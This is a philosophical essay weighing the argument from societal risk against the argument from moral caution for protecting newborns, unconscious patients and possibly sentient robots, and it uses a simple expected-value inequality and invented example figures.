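Joel Feinberg thought that infants are not persons but that infanticide is still wrong, because kindness towards infants is socially valuable and killing them would tend to weaken it. Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller (2018), in *Beyond Infanticide*, reply that people regard infanticide as wrong in itself, so an explanation should refer to something every infanticide involves. The effects on society vary from case to case. If only these effects made infanticide wrong, killing an infant in secret might be hardly wrong at all, and a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm.

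This objection is most persuasive about torture, but that is also where defenders of the argument from societal risk can most easily avoid it. They can accept a direct duty not to hurt any sentient being, and appeal to the danger to others only to explain why nobody may kill a newborn painlessly. This answers only part of the objection, because most people believe that killing her wrongs her too. The objection is much weaker for a permanently unconscious patient who never expressed any wishes about her treatment. It is not clear that surgeons would wrong her by taking her heart, so the effects on other people may be the right kind of reason to forbid it.

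Another reply is that the justification of a rule can differ from the motives of those who follow it. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in the 1950s, with promises as one example. A society may have good reason to keep the practice of promising because it is useful, but a woman who repays a loan on time does so because she promised. Similarly, a nurse who comforts a crying newborn is thinking about the newborn, not about the risk to other people. English's version of the argument even requires such concern, because she thinks adults are safer when people feel sympathy for infants themselves.

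The reply answers the objection that the argument recommends cold and calculating motives, but it does not explain how the torturer can wrong the infant if the rule against torture exists for the sake of others. Vehmas and Curtis help explain this by distinguishing the source of a value from its object. They think people should treat a corpse with respect even on a desert island with nobody else present. The corpse has no interests, but respect is appropriate because of its relation to the person who died. If they are right, the reason for a duty can lie outside the thing the duty concerns. An infant's right might then come from other people's needs and still belong to her.

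Their distinction shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that useful rules create rights. Carruthers needs contractualism to show that. The case of promises also differs from that of infants. The woman who repaid her loan can learn that promising is a useful social practice without concluding that she was wrong to feel bound. The nurse, however, believes that the newborn's distress matters regardless of any practice. If it mattered only because of its effects on adults, her belief would be false, even if useful.

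Rule-consequentialists have a more ambitious reply. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. On this view, an adult's right not to be killed also depends on the effects of a general rule. A critic who says effects are the wrong kind of reason for protecting an infant would have to say the same about protecting an adult.

However, rule-consequentialists normally count everyone's welfare, including infants'. A rule against torturing infants has good consequences mainly because it prevents infants from suffering. The benefit to adults is an additional reason for the rule, so rule-consequentialists don't need the argument from societal risk to explain why infants matter. They may still need it to explain a strict ban on killing infants, even when killing one would save many lives.

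But if only the welfare of rational agents counts when people choose the rules, as it does for Carruthers's contractors, then an adult's right rests partly on its benefits to her, while an infant's right rests entirely on its benefits to others. The two rights may be equally strong, but their justifications differ, and the critic can object to one justification without objecting to the other.

Some critics will say that rule-consequentialism gives the wrong reason for protecting adults too. A man who has survived torture may agree that a ban on torture has excellent effects, but he is unlikely to think that the wrong done to him was the breaking of a beneficial rule. Giving the same explanation for everyone treats infants and adults equally, but the explanation could still be wrong.

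### Telling people the reason

If everyone accepted the argument, people would believe that infants are protected only for the sake of adults, and they might respect that protection less. Spreading the argument could then cause the damage it is supposed to prevent.

This is a particular problem for Carruthers, whose slippery slope argument assumes that people generalise carelessly. The public would have to hear that only rational agents' interests count when the contractors choose the rules, and that infants have rights because excluding them would be dangerous. People who can't keep track of a reason for excluding infants may also lose track of this reason for including them. If people can follow such a complicated explanation, they can probably also follow a theory on which rights develop as children grow up, and Carruthers loses his main reason for rejecting that theory.

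Keeping the explanation secret would not help him. If the true justification for infants' rights would not survive free and open discussion, the rule fails the condition he sets for moral rules in a modern society. If a small group of philosophers understood the justification and taught everyone else something simpler, they would also be asking people to accept a morality without knowing its basis.

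One answer is that people can value something while knowing that its value depends on society. People know that a banknote is worth something only because others will accept it, yet few are careless with money. If protecting infants makes everyone safer, people who understand this have a reason to go on protecting them. But someone stranded alone on an island would burn banknotes to keep warm. A person who cared about infants only because protecting them makes everyone safer might feel free to harm one when nobody else could find out, which is when infants most need others to care about them.

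A better answer is that most people's feelings about infants do not come from a theory. Parents love their babies before they consider whether babies have rights, and a philosophical explanation is unlikely to change that love. Laws and everyday practices probably influence people's feelings about infants much more than books about contractualism do. A society could therefore protect newborns securely even if some of its members publicly doubted that newborns have moral status.

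A dispute about infants' organs shows the limits of this answer. Peter Singer and Deane Wells opposed taking organs from infants because they thought an attitude of care and protection towards infants was important for the welfare of all children. Rodger and colleagues reply that if everyone accepted Singer's view, people would regard infants and older children as different kinds of being with different rights, and could treat infants as a source of organs while still protecting older children. Rodger and colleagues may be assuming that feelings change as easily as beliefs. Parents convinced by Singer's arguments would still find it hard to love one baby after using another as a source of organs.

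Doctors and researchers might find it easier to separate the two, since they would be working with other people's children and would have a professional justification for what they did. If they could learn to treat infants as resources without becoming a danger to anyone else, premise 2 would be false in their case. If they could not, teaching them that infants have no claim of their own would be risky. The safest policy would be to teach people that infants matter for their own sake, but a defender of the argument from societal risk can honestly do this only if she has some other reason to believe it.

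### What psychological accounts permit

A direct account does not automatically protect infants better. Rodger and colleagues examine accounts on which only beings with fairly advanced psychological capacities, such as rational agency or self-awareness, are persons with a serious right to life. Philosophers once thought it enough to object that such accounts permit infanticide. Some defenders now accept this, so Rodger and colleagues look for consequences that are harder to accept.

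On some versions, even toddlers might lack the necessary capacities. Psychologists often test self-awareness by seeing whether children recognise themselves in a mirror, which they commonly do only between 18 and 24 months. According to research that Rodger and colleagues cite, children do not see themselves as persisting through time until they are three or four. Mirror test results also vary between cultures. In one study of children aged 18 to 20 months, more than half of those from Germany, Greece and Costa Rica passed, but only 4% of those from Cameroon did. Nobody would conclude that the Cameroonian children had a weaker right to life, so the test is a poor way to decide who has one.

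Rodger and colleagues then describe what people might do to an infant who is not yet a person. Surgeons could kill a healthy infant for her organs if these would save several persons. Researchers could experiment on her while she was alive, provided they gave her enough painkillers. McMahan had already concluded from his own theory that it may be permissible to take organs from orphaned newborns to save other children, although he admitted to "significant misgivings and considerable unease". The newborn in the vaccine trial is in almost the same position.

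Their other examples concern sexual abuse and discrimination. Some philosophers explain the special wrongness of rape by saying that it overrides a person's will about something central to her identity. This explanation does not cover infants, who have no such will. Discrimination raises a similar problem. Sorting pebbles by colour is not racist, so if infants are outside the moral community, it is hard to explain why killing one because of her skin colour is worse than killing one for some other reason.

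Psychological accounts can explain more than these examples suggest. An abused child may suffer for the rest of her life, and the person she becomes can object to what someone did to her as an infant. But this reason, which DeGrazia and Millum also use, depends on her survival. If the abuser went on to kill her, this objection to the abuse would no longer apply, which is an appalling result. Her sentience would still be a reason against causing her pain, but she might not have felt any.

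The argument from societal risk can fill some of these gaps. If a society allowed people to kill infants because of their skin colour, adults with the same skin colour would have obvious reason to fear for their rights. Rodger and colleagues acknowledge that the sexual abuse of infants might encourage some people to abuse older children. In both cases the danger is easy to understand, and no legitimate benefit would outweigh it. The argument is much less reliable when killing an infant would bring a large benefit, for example if her organs could save several children or her death could speed up the development of a vaccine.

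But sexual abuse is also where an indirect reason seems most inadequate. Few people would accept that the danger to older children is the main reason why nobody may abuse an infant. The argument supports the right rule, but the objection that it gives the wrong reason remains just as strong.

These arguments don't show that psychological accounts are false, because they rely on strong moral convictions, and a defender can question whether those are reliable in every unusual case. Accounts based on potential or on membership of a rational kind avoid the counterexamples, but they also seem to give fetuses and even embryos the same moral status as adults. Rodger and colleagues welcome this as a challenge to some common defences of abortion. Someone who finds it equally hard to believe that an embryo has full moral status and that an infant has none will want a different account or a combination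 of accounts.

DeGrazia and Millum offer such a combination, supplementing their direct account with an appeal to the social benefits of legal rights. They need that appeal only for humans whom their other arguments leave without rights, such as the newborn in the vaccine trial and people whose disabilities will always prevent them from becoming persons. If rational agency were the only basis of moral status, the appeal would have to cover more humans.

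DeGrazia and Millum admit that this protection depends on people's attitudes. A society might not be troubled by conscripting unwanted infants or severely disabled people for the common good, and these individuals would then lack the protection of rights. They call this a theoretical pill they have to swallow, though only a slightly bitter one because everyone's interests would still count equally. But equal consideration might not protect the newborn in the vaccine trial, since the interests of thousands of patients would also count and could easily outweigh hers.

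## If moral status is in doubt, does the argument add anything to caution?

The argument from doubt, or caution, gives a simpler reason for protecting newborns than the danger to everyone else. Leaving them unprotected would be a terrible wrong if they have moral status, but protecting them would only waste some effort if they don't. If this argument justifies protecting every being of uncertain status, the appeal to the moral climate may be unnecessary.

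### Why one mistake may be worse than the other

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, choosing between two plans for a research project. His ten ethics advisers all approve of plan B. Six also approve of plan A, but the other four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Even if the six are right, he seems to care too little about the chance of doing something terrible.

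Moller thinks people can make serious moral mistakes even when they know all the facts. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", once captained a slave ship. He later turned against the slave trade because he came to see how wrong it was, without learning anything new about it. A philosopher convinced that newborns lack moral status may likewise know as much about newborns as her opponents do and still be mistaken.

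In 80,000 Hours' *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), similar reasoning leads to vegetarianism. Even someone who thinks that killing animals for food is probably not wrong has reason to avoid it, because if it is wrong, it is nearly as bad as murder, and the benefit is not comparably large.

Frank's choice is easy because he gives up almost nothing by choosing plan B. Moller doesn't think people must avoid every moral risk, whatever they must give up to do so. He thinks they should also consider how likely the wrong is, how serious it would be, whether they are responsible for having to choose, and whether the alternative is morally risky too. This last question matters a great deal in the vaccine trial because a utilitarian may think it wrong to spare the newborn if thousands of patients then die, so the researchers have no option that every plausible moral theory allows.

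### Danaher's criticism

In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, Danaher calls this reasoning "risk asymmetry" because it relies on one mistake being much worse than the other. He accepts the method, but thinks people who use it often overlook the harm of wrongly granting moral status. His main example is robots and other artificial beings. People who worried about the rights of machines that felt nothing would have less time, attention and money for humans who need help.

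Danaher points out that there are only so many hours in a day, even if concern for others grows with use, as one might hope. He has two children and would like to think that parents don't love their first child less when a second arrives.

Danaher also cites *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, by Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, which studied about a thousand Americans. Participants placed entities such as family, strangers, animals and rainforests at different distances from the centre of a circle of moral concern. About a third ranked animals and nature above stigmatised or marginalised humans, yet they showed no more total concern than the others. Danaher fears that machines could displace humans in the same way. He adds that people could avoid the opposite mistake, mistreating a machine that has moral status, by not building machines whose status is doubtful. For artificial beings, then,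 wrongly granting moral status may be the worse mistake.

The study only weakly supports this conclusion. Danaher himself notes that the sample was not representative and that other researchers would need to repeat the work. The study also compared different people, and two groups can show the same total concern even if no individual has a fixed amount of it. To find out whether new concern displaces old, researchers would have to follow people as they came to care about animals or machines. The experiment by Costello and Hodson points the other way, since students who read that animals are like humans then saw immigrants as more human.

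Defenders of caution have other replies. Sebo agrees that both mistakes are bad, but thinks it is worse to treat someone as an object than to treat an object as someone. He would limit the harm of including too many beings by giving priority to those more likely to matter. Danaher concedes that his criticism is much less persuasive if the beings receive only low moral status, which would take little from anyone else. A right not to be killed mainly requires people to leave a being alone, which takes much less of their attention than caring for it would.

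The criticism is also weaker for newborns. A society can't avoid the question by deciding not to have newborns, and most people already care about them. But Danaher is right that defenders of caution have to consider the downsides of protection, which in the vaccine trial are far greater than some wasted attention.

### Combining caution with societal risk

Someone who accepts both arguments can add the two reasons together. A society should then protect a group of beings when

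*qV* + *S* > *C*

Here *q* is the probability that these beings have moral status, *V* is the wrong done to them if they have it and the society leaves them unprotected, *S* is the expected effect of protection on other people's rights, and *C* is the cost of protection.

These quantities need a common unit, so let one unit be the wrong of unjustly killing one adult. If protecting the beings prevents ten murders of adults a year, *S* is 10, and if it leads to ten more, *S* is −10. *C* is harder to convert. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save her, so suppose that a death from disease counts as half a unit, and that money counts according to how many such deaths it could have prevented. *C* also includes any rights that the protection restricts directly, such as a pregnant woman's right to refuse surgery. *S* covers only later changes in how people treat one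 another, so that the same harm isn't counted twice.

*V* measures the wrong done to a being, which may be greater than the harm. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen imagines someone who hacks into his accounts and secretly invests his money at a profit. He is better off, but the hacker has still wronged him by interfering with his control over his own life.

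On caution alone, the society should protect the beings when *qV* > *C*, that is, when *q* > *C*/*V*. Including *S* changes that threshold to (*C* − *S*)/*V*. If *S* is positive, the argument from societal risk changes what the society should do when *C* is at least *qV* but less than *qV* + *S*. If *S* is greater than *C*, the society should protect the beings even if they certainly have no moral status.

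### Objections to the weighing

If *q* is 1, the inequality also applies to ordinary adults. Suppose that killing one adult would make a vaccine available early enough to save a thousand patients. *V* is then 1 and *C* is 500, so the inequality would permit the researchers to kill him unless sparing him prevented about 500 murders. Regan would reject this kind of calculation.

A rights theorist could try to repair the inequality by making *V* enormous, say a million units for each killing. But then a one-in-a-thousand chance that an embryo has moral status would count for as much as a thousand murders. Danaher mentions an extreme version of this problem, in which a tiny chance that rocks are conscious gives us a reason not to stand on them. He reports that Moller would ignore such chances, as people do in other decisions, but finds this reply incomplete because it is unclear how large a chance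 must be before it counts.

Some rights theorists would refuse to weigh rather than change the numbers. They could hold that once a being is likely enough to have rights, a society must respect those rights whatever the consequences. *S* would then matter only for beings less likely to have them.

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) objects to using probabilities when the doubt is about morality rather than fact. He agrees that Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser, must not use an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha, by contrast, has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded that it is permissible. In the example she is right, though she still has some doubts. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering a steak.

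One of his arguments concerns the principle that an act is wrong if it might be wrong and a definitely permissible alternative exists. Someone who was certain of this principle, and knew that she was unsure whether eating meat is permissible but sure that eating vegetables is, could conclude that eating meat is wrong. She would then no longer be unsure, so the principle removes the doubt it is meant to address. The inequality avoids this problem because *q* is only the probability that a being has moral status. Someone can be confident that a society should protect newborns, all things considered, while remaining unsure whether they have moral status.

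Weatherson also thinks that people who hedge in this way care about avoiding wrongdoing in the abstract rather than about whatever makes an act wrong. This seems unfair to many cautious people. A nurse who is unsure whether a newborn matters morally may be reluctant to harm the baby because of what the baby could lose, rather than out of a wish to avoid wrongdoing.

If Weatherson is right, caution still applies to patients who may or may not be conscious, since their doctors are unsure about a fact, as Carla is. But philosophers who disagree about newborns mostly agree on what newborns can do and disagree about whether it is enough for moral status, so on Weatherson's view *qV* should not influence that case. *S* should still influence it, because whether permission to kill newborns leads to more murders is a factual question. The argument from societal risk can therefore give someone who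 rejects moral hedging a reason to protect newborns that the argument from caution cannot.

### Three invented cases

The figures below are invented, and Moller warns against treating factors like these as more precise than they are. Each row describes what would happen in one year.

| Beings in question | *q* | *V* | *qV* | *S* | *C* | Protect on caution alone? | Protect once *S* is included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
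| 100 unwanted newborns | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 permanently unconscious patients | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 lifelike robots | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | −5 | 6 | Yes | No |

The unwanted newborns are children whom their parents would kill if the law allowed it. Bringing them up uses money that could have saved 40 patients, so *C* is 20. Preventing ten murders of adults is a serious benefit, but it doesn't change the decision, because caution alone is enough to justify protecting the newborns. *S* would have to fall to −70 before the society had as much reason to leave them unprotected as to protect them.

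On the same assumptions, the newborn in the vaccine trial gets much less protection. Her death counts for 0.9, while *C* is 500 if an earlier vaccine would save a thousand patients. Caution falls far short of protecting her, and the argument from societal risk would succeed only if sparing her prevented about 500 murders.

According to a nearly perfect test, none of the unconscious patients will ever be conscious again. Most are too old or ill to be donors, but surgeons could transplant eight of their hearts to save eight people. Because *qV* is only a tenth of a unit, the decision depends almost entirely on *S*. The society should protect the patients if *S* is above 3.9 and allow the surgery if it is below. The same would be true of infants born without most of their brain, if the figures were similar.

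Without a law against it, the robots' owners would scrap them. Probably all of the robots have moral status or none do, so the society faces a 1% chance of permitting a thousand serious wrongs. Caution favours protecting them by 10 units to 6. But if the law somehow led to five extra murders, the total in favour would fall to 5, which is less than the 6 against, and the society should not pass it.

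### How protection could weaken respect for rights

Suppose the police fine a wheelchair user for damaging a delivery robot that was blocking her way. Her neighbours may resent the law that put the robot first. If stories like this became common, people might take appeals to rights less seriously, even from a prisoner whom guards had beaten. Courts that spent time on robots would also have less time for prisoners. Danaher's worry about limited attention is also relevant, because people who receive less concern may be easier to abuse.

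Protecting a new kind of being could also blur the useful distinction between humans and animals. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis argued in 2003 against creating creatures that are part human and part animal. They feared that people would be confused about the creatures' moral status, and that breaking down the distinction could threaten the social order. Carruthers relies on that distinction to keep every human safe, so giving human rights to a creature on the border might make his rule less stable. But the chapter points out that many people already live with confusion about the moral status of fetuses, apes and patients in a vegetative state.

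None of this shows that *S* is negative for any actual being. Resentment is a disturbing reason to withhold protection. After the American Civil War, white supremacists murdered many newly freed people. If *S* includes such murders, a violent enough reaction would count against abolishing slavery, even though the murderers were in the wrong. When *q* is high, only an extreme reaction could outweigh *qV*. Even so, many rights theorists would deny that people can weaken someone else's claim to protection by threatening violence. Their objection is more convincing for violent resentment than for confusion or neglect, which people may cause without meaning harm.

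### When *S* could be almost anything

The available evidence, from the history of infanticide to experiments on cruelty, does not support figures as precise as those in the table. Suppose researchers could say only that *S* was between −2 and 12 for both the unwanted newborns and the unconscious patients. For the newborns, *qV* + *S* would be between 88 and 102, far above the cost of 20, so a better estimate of *S* would not change the decision. For the patients, it would be between −1.9 and 12.1, and the cost is 4, so the society could not tell from the range alone whether to protect them.

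It might use the average value of *S*. If every value from −2 to 12 is equally likely, the average is 5, which makes the total 5.1 and narrowly favours protection. But someone who thinks small effects are more likely may arrive at an average of 1 and allow the surgery. The same evidence is compatible with both estimates, so the decision depends on what each person believed about society before seeing that evidence.

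Being cautious about *S* does not automatically favour protection, even if, as a defender of the argument may say, society should guard against the worst outcome when so little is known. If *S* is really 12, allowing the surgery leads to twelve murders. If *S* is really −2, forbidding it leads to two murders and leaves eight patients to die for lack of a heart. In the common unit, the surgery could be the wrong choice by about 8 units, and the ban by about 6. That small difference depends entirely on where the invented range ends.

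### What better evidence would change

Suppose doctors put *q* at 0.4 for 100 unresponsive patients, then lowered it to 0.001 after a new brain scan. The contribution from caution would fall from 40 units to 0.1, but most of *S* might remain, because *S* depends on how people respond to a law that lets surgeons kill these patients.

Better evidence about society would have the opposite effect. If several countries allowed the surgery, and careful comparisons over many years found that nobody else was in greater danger, researchers could conclude that *S* was close to zero. But they would have learned nothing about whether the patients were conscious, so the case from caution would be as strong as before.

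The two kinds of evidence overlap somewhat. Surgeons who know that a patient feels nothing may find it easier to keep their sympathy for everyone else, and an accurate test makes it harder for officials to apply the category too broadly. A discovery about the patients' minds could therefore reduce *S* somewhat as well as *q*. It would have less effect on a danger that came from the reasons judges gave for the law.

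For newborns, a brain scan may not settle *q*, because the main disagreement is about which capacities matter morally. With some artificial systems, there may be no fact to discover. Mogensen suggests that if the mind is wholly physical, there may be no definite answer to whether a computer that processed information exactly as a brain does would be conscious. When someone attends to her own pain, her brain is in a certain biological state and is also processing information in a certain pattern. The computer would have only the pattern, and nothing in her idea of pain determines whether it refers to the pattern or to the biological state.

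He compares her to someone who looks out from a cabin every morning, sees a blurred shape moving on a distant mountain and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer, but one day a robot deer walks past. The observer has never thought about the shapes carefully enough to settle whether the robot is "one of those". If consciousness is like this, it is hard to say what *q* would be the probability of, and more research on the computer would not help. Researchers could still estimate *S* by finding out whether people who abused such machines became crueller to one another.
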